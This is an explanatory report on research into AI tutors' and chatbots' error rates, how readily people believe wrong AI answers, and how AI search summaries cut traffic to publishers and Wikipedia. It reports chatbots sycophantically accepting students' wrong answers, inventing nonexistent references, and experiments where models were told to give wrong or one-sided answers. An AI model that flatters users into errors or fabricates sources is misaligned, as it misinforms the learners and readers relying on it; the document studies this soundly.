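Knowing the subject helps people spot AI errors, but professional training is not enough. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting hallucinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

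Even learners who notice a mistake may not become more careful. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students usually explained away or played down their tutor's mistakes, whether they thought the tutor was a person or an AI. One student's AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer and then displayed the correct one. The student explained, "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess".

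Children may also call a chatbot trustworthy without meaning that its answers are right. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some of those aged 10 to 13 deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers, and still called them trustworthy because they did what their makers intended. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask children whether they trust AI. It doesn't show that chatbots had fooled these children, who knew the answers were wrong.

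### How often AI tutors are wrong

Leading models now get nearly full marks on some school exams, but a tutor also has to judge a student's reasoning. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up, distinguishes two ways to fail at this. A chatbot can miss an error, such as by congratulating a pupil who writes that 7 × 8 = 54, or it can report a false error, such as by rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer.

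Sycophancy makes chatbots more likely to miss students' errors. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes a test of five models whose accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. Chatbots may therefore be least reliable for the students who most need correcting. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that models that solved mathematics problems well still struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they had the correct solution. Newer models may do better.

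KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a 2024 study in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT to write lesson material in the form of worked solutions to algebra and statistics problems. About a third were wrong. The researchers found ways to reduce the errors, but 13% of the statistics solutions were still wrong.

Giving the model the right answers reduces errors but doesn't remove them all. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich in January 2024, using the correct answers and marking guidelines it had been given. About 7% of its 2,389 comments contained errors, or roughly two for each of the 70 students. The researchers defined errors broadly, including anything that might mislead or confuse someone in a first statistics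 course.

The lowest error rate comes from a 2025 trial in five British secondary schools by Google and Eedi, which runs an online mathematics platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages to pupils aged 13 to 15. Human tutors read every draft before it was sent and changed about a quarter of them. When the tutors later reviewed their changes, they found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. This count leaves out any error that a tutor approved. The model also had an easier task than an ordinary chatbot, because it received an explanation of the misconception behind each pupil's wrong answer.

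The difference between these rates matters a great deal if learners seldom notice errors. If students caught 15% of a tutor's errors, as in the statistics experiment, an error rate of 7% would mean that about six messages in every 100 contained an error the student missed. At LearnLM's rate, about one message in 850 would, even without human tutors to check the drafts.

Students who ask a general chatbot about their homework usually don't give it the correct answers. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard physics tests, 100 times each. It answered 76% correctly in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who asked again would not have discovered the mistake. Trouble reading the images probably caused some of the errors, as leading models also did badly on the image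 questions in Google's FACTS tests. But students who photograph a worksheet are also asking the chatbot to read an image.

Switching to a newer model does not always improve an AI tutor. Researchers at the University of Wollongong in Australia took cases in which SmartTest, a tutor based on ChatGPT-4, had given students poor feedback, and reran them with newer models such as ChatGPT-4.5. The newer models were not consistently better, even though testing only cases the old model had handled poorly should have favoured them.

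No More Marking, a British assessment company, argues that AI tutors should have to compete with textbooks and older tutoring software, which it says have error rates at or near zero. By that standard, an error rate of 7% is poor, while 0.1% may be acceptable.

### Invented references

An invented reference is easier to check than most errors, because a reader can look up whether the work exists. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics. In those papers, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that do not exist.

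Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that GPT-4o invented about 20% of the references in the reviews it wrote of mental health research. The rate was 6% for depression but almost 30% for two less familiar disorders, which fits the general pattern of models doing worse on obscure subjects. GPT-4o is now an old model. A chatbot that searches the web can link to real works, but those works may not support what it writes.

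In September 2025 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that an official plan for reforming schools in Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 references to works that apparently did not exist. One was to a film that appears as a made-up example in a university's guide to citing sources. An AI model trained on the guide could have repeated the example as a real source, but a person could also have copied it, so the reference doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

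Schools should be careful about accusing students based on automatic checks, because the software can wrongly report real works as missing, as it did with the survey papers on language models.

### Learning from summaries and from web pages

Students can also learn less from an AI answer that contains no errors. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People who learned about a topic from AI summaries tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same.

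Participants then wrote advice based on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the AI users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the effort of searching the web, which requires people to find sources and put the information together themselves.

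The study therefore measured depth of knowledge, not false beliefs. Its results also may not fully apply to students. PsyPost points out that the early experiments asked people to imagine advising a friend and did not tie their pay to the quality of their advice. A student with an exam to pass might read a summary more carefully.

Shallower learning could still make errors harder to catch. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* suggests that someone who opens several pages may see that they disagree. Someone who reads a single summary gets no such warning. AI summaries could plausibly lead to false beliefs in this way, but these experiments did not test that.

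### What trials of AI tutors can show

Trials in real classes measure whether students learn more. The Hechinger Report describes one in which Turkish high school students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a test. ChatGPT's wrong answers may have contributed to the lower scores, but so may a lack of practice at solving problems alone.

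Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That is enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The strongest students gained the most.

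*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools from using the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were similar without the AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

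None of these trials can isolate the effect of wrong answers, because a tutor also changes how much students practise, how long they persist and what their teacher does. Researchers would have to compare two groups using the same tutor, with the errors corrected for only one group. The planted-error experiments come close to this, but they last for a session instead of a term.

Good evidence on these questions is scarce. A Stanford University review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

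### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts restricted students' use of AI in September 2026. New York's rules pause its use for a year for students through eighth grade, about 600,000 children, and allow limited use in high schools (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). The rules make exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. Los Angeles is using software to block generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets for the 2026–27 school year while it writes new guidelines (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

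The New York and Los Angeles school districts both blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that by the following summer, New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

Factual errors by AI do not seem to have been the main reason for the new restrictions. New York introduced its rules alongside limits on screen time, and *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) presents the Los Angeles decision as part of a wider effort to limit classroom technology. New York also barred teachers from using AI for grading, possibly because of doubts about its accuracy, but there are other reasons to want a person to grade students' work.

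Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that the restrictions don't cover students' own devices. A student can still ask a general chatbot at home, where there is no answer key and perhaps no adult to notice a mistake. If the rules replace supervised use at school with use at home, students could encounter more wrong answers.

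## Testing whether users come to believe wrong answers

An error rate measures how often answers are wrong, which can differ from how often people are misinformed, because readers may overlook a wrong statement, doubt it or learn the truth later. Some people would also have got the question wrong using an ordinary search, by misreading a page or giving up too early.

### A worked example with and without AI

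Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one factual question and it gives 50 of them a wrong answer. (These numbers are invented.) Of those, 45 read the part that is wrong, 36 of the 45 believe it, and 6 of the 36 later come across the right answer. That leaves 30 people misinformed, or 3% of everyone who asked, compared with an error rate of 5%.

Now suppose that the same 1,000 people had used an ordinary search engine instead, and that 26 of them had ended up with a false belief. The chatbot has misinformed only four more people than search would have, but they are mostly not the same people:

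| | Not misinformed by search | Misinformed by search |
|---|---|---|
| Not misinformed by the chatbot | 950 | 20 |
| Misinformed by the chatbot | 24 | 6 |

The chatbot leaves 24 people worse off than search would have, and 20 better off. A trial comparing averages would correctly find 3.0% misinformed with the chatbot and 2.6% with search, and would probably detect no difference. An experiment on the 50 people who received wrong answers would find, also correctly, that most of them believed what they read.

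The reading step can remove more errors than it does in this example, because a long answer includes many facts the reader didn't ask for. In the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues at Washington University, the average summary made about 13 claims, and 4.1% of claims conflicted with at least one cited page, or roughly one conflicting claim for every two summaries. But someone who wanted a single fact, such as when a match starts, would get a conflicting claim only about 4% of the time, if errors are no more common in the facts people look for than in the rest.

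### Chatbots compared with search in the UK

The best evidence on average effects comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with a series of randomised trials.

The researchers surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The question covered current affairs of any kind, though the researchers describe this as information relevant to people's vote. When people were asked separately which sources they had used to follow politics, only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television. The 13% is therefore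 probably a high estimate.

The trials involved 2,858 other people, of whom 1,147 took part in the comparison of chatbots with search. They first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Half of the statements were true and half were false. Each person then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two subjects showed how much people's answers change when they rate the same statements twice without researching them.

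Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, and the effect was almost the same with a chatbot as with search. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. These numbers are coefficients in a statistical model, not points on the seven-point scale. The overall benefit of doing research was 0.26 in the same units, so chatbot users would have gained about 30% less than search users at the bottom of the interval and about two-thirds more at the top.

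That interval is too wide to show that the difference was negligible, though many people will read the result as "no difference". Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides. The trial is still good evidence that using a chatbot for this kind of research doesn't make people much worse informed. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

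The other 1,711 people took part in trials of GPT-4o alone. The researchers told some versions of the model to support whatever the user already believed, and others to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a clear difference to which statements people believed (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). The instructions were about people's views on the issues, so the model may still have given accurate facts.

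In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, its plain-language account of the study, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". This is reasonable for the questions it tested, but all four issues are prominent ones in a single country, with plenty of reliable text for a model to learn from, and models do worst on obscure facts. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones usually search the web and probably make fewer mistakes, and search engines now often show an AI summary, so repeating the trial today would not make the same comparison.

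Most importantly, the trial didn't separate people who received a wrong answer from those who received a right one. If the chatbots made few mistakes on these subjects, the trial mainly tested what people learn from correct answers.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Researchers studying the effects of wrong AI answers have to make sure the tool gives some. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) did this with a shopping task in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 90 Americans to choose between two cars for a delivery business, picking the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5 that gave a direct answer without links.

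On the first four pairs of cars, AI users chose correctly 95% of the time and search users 92%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI users took about half as long. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for one of the cars, a Toyota 4Runner. It gave the space with the back seats up, when the task called for the space with the seats folded down. On this pair, 93% of search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of AI users.

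The 47% of AI users who chose correctly were those who had received the right figure, which the tool gave in reply to some wordings of the question, so their choices don't show that they spotted the mistake. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was strangely small for such a large car. Afterwards, the AI users and the search users rated their tools equally reliable.

In a second experiment with an older model, the researchers highlighted measurements that the model gave with low confidence. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, and more than half did with it. So people were willing to check when given a sign that they should.

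*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

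In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give the correct answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one.

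Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure, but it includes the roughly half of puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If the chatbot affected people's answers only when they consulted it, a wrong answer from it reduced their chance of being right by about 27 percentage points.

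Access to the chatbot also raised people's self-rated confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles overall, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% and 75%). In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), this made people far more likely to override bad advice, but the chatbot's wrong answers still reduced their accuracy.

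### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People who can't answer a question may still know that they can't. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that are seldom described online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

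In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI for advice, but in the fifth, the advice appeared automatically for those assigned to see it, as an AI summary does. The table shows the fifth experiment's results when nobody was paid for accuracy. The figures for wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" or no answer |
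|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI advice shown automatically | 7% | 92% | 1% |

The share of right answers fell by about three-quarters, so the advice replaced correct answers with wrong ones as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

People who give a wrong answer may know that they are only guessing, but the third experiment also asked people how confident they were. Their confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. This suggests that people had come to believe most of those wrong answers, at least for the moment.

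Small payments helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice less often. In the fifth experiment, where participants couldn't avoid the advice, payment doubled the share of right answers to 14%. Even with payment, only 7% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 39% among people who were paid but had no AI advice.

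These experiments show what happens when an AI tool is almost always wrong, which is far from normal. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often answered correctly, though all of them failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The experiments also compared the AI tool with people's memories rather than with search, and someone who wanted to know the colour of a uniform could look at a picture.

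### Whether people can tell good answers from bad

Wrong answers would do less harm if people could tell which answers were likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 Americans a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

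The researchers then measured how often people rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations did it about 59% to 60% of the time. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

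Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People gave much lower ratings when a model's explanation began with "I am not sure".

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Few participants knew much about the subjects, so accepting the model's answer was often sensible. The models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are old now, and the researchers had selected questions that covered a wide range of difficulty. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to notice.

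Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that experience teaches people when to be careful only if they learn the right answers. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

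When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference the researchers do not regard as real. Participants generally trusted the assistant from the start and became warier only when they found out it had been wrong.

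An assistant told to defend a falsehood is more persuasive than a chatbot that makes an unintended mistake and may correct it when challenged. But the result on feedback probably applies more widely. Someone given the wrong date for a battle may never find out, unlike someone given the wrong bus time, who finds out at the bus stop. This could explain why learners reported so few of the chatbot's errors in the statistics experiment, where nobody marked their answers as they went along.

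All the experiments described here measured answers or beliefs within a single session, so they can't show how many people would have discovered the truth a week later or forgotten what they had read.

### One-sided summaries on search pages

AI summaries can also influence people without stating a clear falsehood. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with mock search pages in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. The audit of AI Overviews, by a different team, cites this experiment. In April 2025, 2,004 American adults each looked at a page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral.

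Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write it from the 12 results but to mention only benefits or only harms, so it added no new information to the page. For example, the favourable summary said that raw milk may protect children from asthma and allergies, but left out the dangers.

Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale, for instance from harmful to beneficial. Those who saw a favourable summary gave ratings 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and those who saw an unfavourable one gave ratings 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 60th or the 40th percentile. Unfavourable summaries also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported,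 while favourable ones had no clear effect on either.

The unfavourable summaries influenced attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade, and favourable summaries worked best on people who knew little about the subject.

Real search engines aren't normally designed to give one-sided answers, and participants couldn't click on the results. The experiment also measured opinions, which can't be right or wrong in the way a date can. But people who saw all 12 results still shifted their opinions towards the summary's position, so a balanced list of links doesn't fully protect readers from an unbalanced answer.

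### How often people check, and how much they trust AI

The simplest protection against a wrong answer is to open a source, but it is unclear how often people do. Pew puts clicks on links in AI summaries at 1%, while the Reuters Institute's survey suggests that a little over two in five people who use chatbots for news regularly click through.

The two figures measure different things. Pew recorded what people did on each search page, including searches for trivial facts that nobody would check. The Reuters Institute asked people to describe their own habits, and only about news from chatbots they had chosen to use. The 1% is therefore the better guide for AI summaries in search.

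Fewer than 99% of readers may believe the summary, since some ignore it and others click on an ordinary result further down the page. But AI summaries seem to discourage clicks on ordinary results too. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) in which AI Overviews increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33% but didn't make people more satisfied.

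In the institute's own survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information rated them as accurate and 89% found them useful, even though other surveys have found little trust in AI. Luettgau and colleagues cite several in which most people did not trust AI to give medical care or legal advice, or to help journalists. In one survey from 2024, trust in AI was about as low as trust in politicians and advertising executives.

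One reason for the contrast is that the groups differ. People who distrust chatbots tend not to use them, and those who notice bad answers may stop. People also find it easier to distrust "AI" in general than to doubt a clear answer to a question they have just asked. People are poor at recognising errors, so the 87% is not evidence that the chatbots were accurate. The car buyers in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues rated their tool as highly reliable just after it had misled many of them.

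Trust does affect who believes wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot's wrong advice. The most enthusiastic users may therefore be the least likely to catch a mistake. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow the wrong advice. Sceptics who avoid chatbots still see AI summaries, and in the film experiments, advice had much the same effect whether or not people had asked for it.

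### How many errors would cancel the benefit

These experiments are compatible with the UK trial, because an AI tool can mislead people whenever it is wrong and still leave them better informed on average. How many errors it can make before its users end up worse off depends on what they would have done without it.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone solved only about 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved about 51%, averaged over right and wrong advice, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still improved results overall. By the same figures, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles to cancel the benefit.

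Search is much harder to beat. In the car experiment, search users chose wrongly 7% to 8% of the time. The AI users who received the wrong cargo space apparently all chose wrongly. If this pattern holds and people are wrong as often as their AI tool is, they would do as well as search users only if the tool's error rate stayed below about 7% or 8%.

This threshold comes from a single task, in which the right answer was easy to find on a manufacturer's or dealer's website. It would be higher for questions that people struggle to answer by searching. But the threshold helps explain why the UK trial found so little difference, since chatbots probably made few mistakes about the basic facts of immigration or climate change. It also suggests where people would do better to search. In October 2026, Claude's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated a third of the time, and a voter who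 looked up the rules on the state's election website would almost certainly have been wrong less often.

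## Effects on publishers, Wikipedia and the web

Many of the sites that AI answers draw on depend on their readers, though a state election office will keep publishing its voting rules however few people visit its website. News sites earn their income from advertising and subscriptions, and Wikipedia gets donations and volunteer editors from among its visitors. When people read an AI answer instead of visiting, these sites lose income or recruits. They may then publish less, which would leave later AI answers with fewer reliable pages to draw on.

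A randomised experiment has measured how much AI summaries reduce clicks. Estimates of lost visits rest on weaker comparisons. The claims that lost visits lead to less writing, and that less writing makes AI answers worse, are mostly inference.

### Clicks on search pages

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. In January 2026, the participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure if there was one.

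| | Usual Google pages | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other sites per search, when Google produced an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks to other sites per search, when it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click, when Google produced an AI Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without such a click, when it did not | 50% | 47% |

The AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks on ordinary, unpaid links by 38% and increased the share of searches without a click by 33%. A revision in June changed these figures to 39.8% and 34.5%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The two groups behaved almost alike when Google produced no AI Overview, so the summaries are very likely the cause. Google produced one for 42% of the searches, so the loss across all searches was about 16% of clicks.

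Almost all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the top of the page. Links inside the summaries offset little of it, since they drew only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen. In the experiment, both groups spent about the same amount of time on the sites they reached and returned to the search page about equally often, although Google has said that people who still click after reading a summary are more valuable visitors.

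The two groups also gave similar ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Nobody tested what the participants had learned, so we don't know which group ended up better informed. The participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and the experiment didn't cover phones.

Pew's earlier study of American browsing, which was not an experiment, found a similar gap. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a 2026 paper, reports that people in Pew's study clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches skewed. Searches that trigger a summary might lead to fewer clicks anyway, but the later experiment suggests that this matters little, because those searches produced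 nearly as many clicks as the rest when the summaries were hidden.

### Visits to Wikipedia

Google gave AI Overviews to all its US users in May 2024 but didn't begin introducing them in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. It compared visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and made the same comparison with French.

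Visits fell in every language between the months before May 2024 and the rest of the year. The average English article went from 4,222 search visits a month to 3,559, which leaves 84.3% of the original number. The average German article kept 89.2%. The effect is the ratio of the two:

0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945

English articles therefore received about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. The shortfall against the French trend is 4.8%. Papers written before the latest revision, in October 2026, quote an earlier estimate of about 15%.

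Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the percentage loss among American readers was probably larger. If all the lost visits were American, Americans' visits from search fell by about 13%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the total loss at roughly 100 million visits a month, which is less than 1% of Wikipedia's page views across all languages. Their estimate leaves out the further articles those visitors would have clicked through to.

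The method assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend. If ChatGPT caught on faster in America than in Germany, ChatGPT caused some of the 5% fall. The result is no longer statistically significant if other causes made the trends diverge by more than about 40% of the largest monthly change seen before May 2024, which is a fairly narrow margin. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A comparison with Japanese articles found a fall of 16.5%, though it covered fewer months and a less similar readership.

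Wikipedia's more recent losses look larger. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, reported that page views by people were about 8% lower than a year before, as Pew Research Center notes. The foundation blames chatbots and AI summaries. That is plausible, but a comparison of two years can't show what would have happened without AI.

### Visits and income at other sites

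Nearly all the best-known figures for publishers come from one company, Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites. Chartbeat found that Google traffic to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*). *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled over the same period, but chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views. PPC Land reports that small publishers had lost 60% of their search traffic by early 2026.

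AI Overviews probably caused only part of this. They reduced clicks by about 16% in the experiment, and some of that loss must have come before the start of the Chartbeat comparison, because Google had already been showing AI Overviews in the US for months. Traffic from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell too. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute cautioned that it was unclear how much of the decline was due to AI Overviews, and that Google had largely kept them off searches for hard news (quoted in *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*).

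When search traffic falls by a third, total readership also falls by much less than that. In February 2026 Google Search supplied 5.8% of page views on the sites that Chartbeat tracks, which include many that don't publish news. If that is what remained after a fall of a third, the sites lost about 3% of all their page views. Sites that get most of their readers from search would lose far more.

Less is known about how much money publishers lose. Xu and colleagues audited AI Overviews in spring 2026 and found advertisements on at least 50.6% of the pages cited in the summaries, including 60% for sport and 28% for health. The owners of these pages lose advertising revenue when they lose visits, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that a site earns between $9 and $31 in advertising per thousand page views. At that rate, a commercial site that lost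 as many visits as Wikipedia did would lose roughly $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

Some site owners report much larger losses. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These cases show how vulnerable a small site can be, though the owners can't rule out other causes, such as a change in how Google ranks their pages. In a survey, 280 media leaders expected, on average, that visits from search engines would fall by another 43% within three years (University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*). Their forecast may be too pessimistic, since they have reason to worry about losing traffic.

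### Whether people are writing less

Wikimedia has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, 404 Media reports in *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Henner (2026) explains in *Wikipedia at 25* that the site recruits editors from readers who notice a mistake or gap in an article, click "edit" and eventually become regulars. An AI summary of the same facts doesn't show readers the edit button.

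Henner is a former chair of Wikimedia's board and wrote his essay with help from Claude. By his figures, new registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. But the decline began years before ChatGPT, and edits rose 37% over the same period. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire", and says article quality has never been better.

Studies have found little effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia editing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found a statistically significant change in the number of editors in only five of the languages it tested, and three of those were languages of places where ChatGPT wasn't available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that don't. Views of the similar articles fell more, but the evidence for a fall in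 editing was weaker. The data in both studies end before Google launched AI Overviews, so a later effect remains possible.

The clearest fall in contributions is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites several studies that found a sharp drop in questions after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow is unusual because asking a question there is itself a contribution, so anyone who asks ChatGPT instead stops contributing immediately, whereas most Wikipedia readers never edited anything. Contributions to Reddit seem to have risen. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, a study by Zhang and colleagues found that exposure to AI Overviews increased the number of comments and commenters there, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

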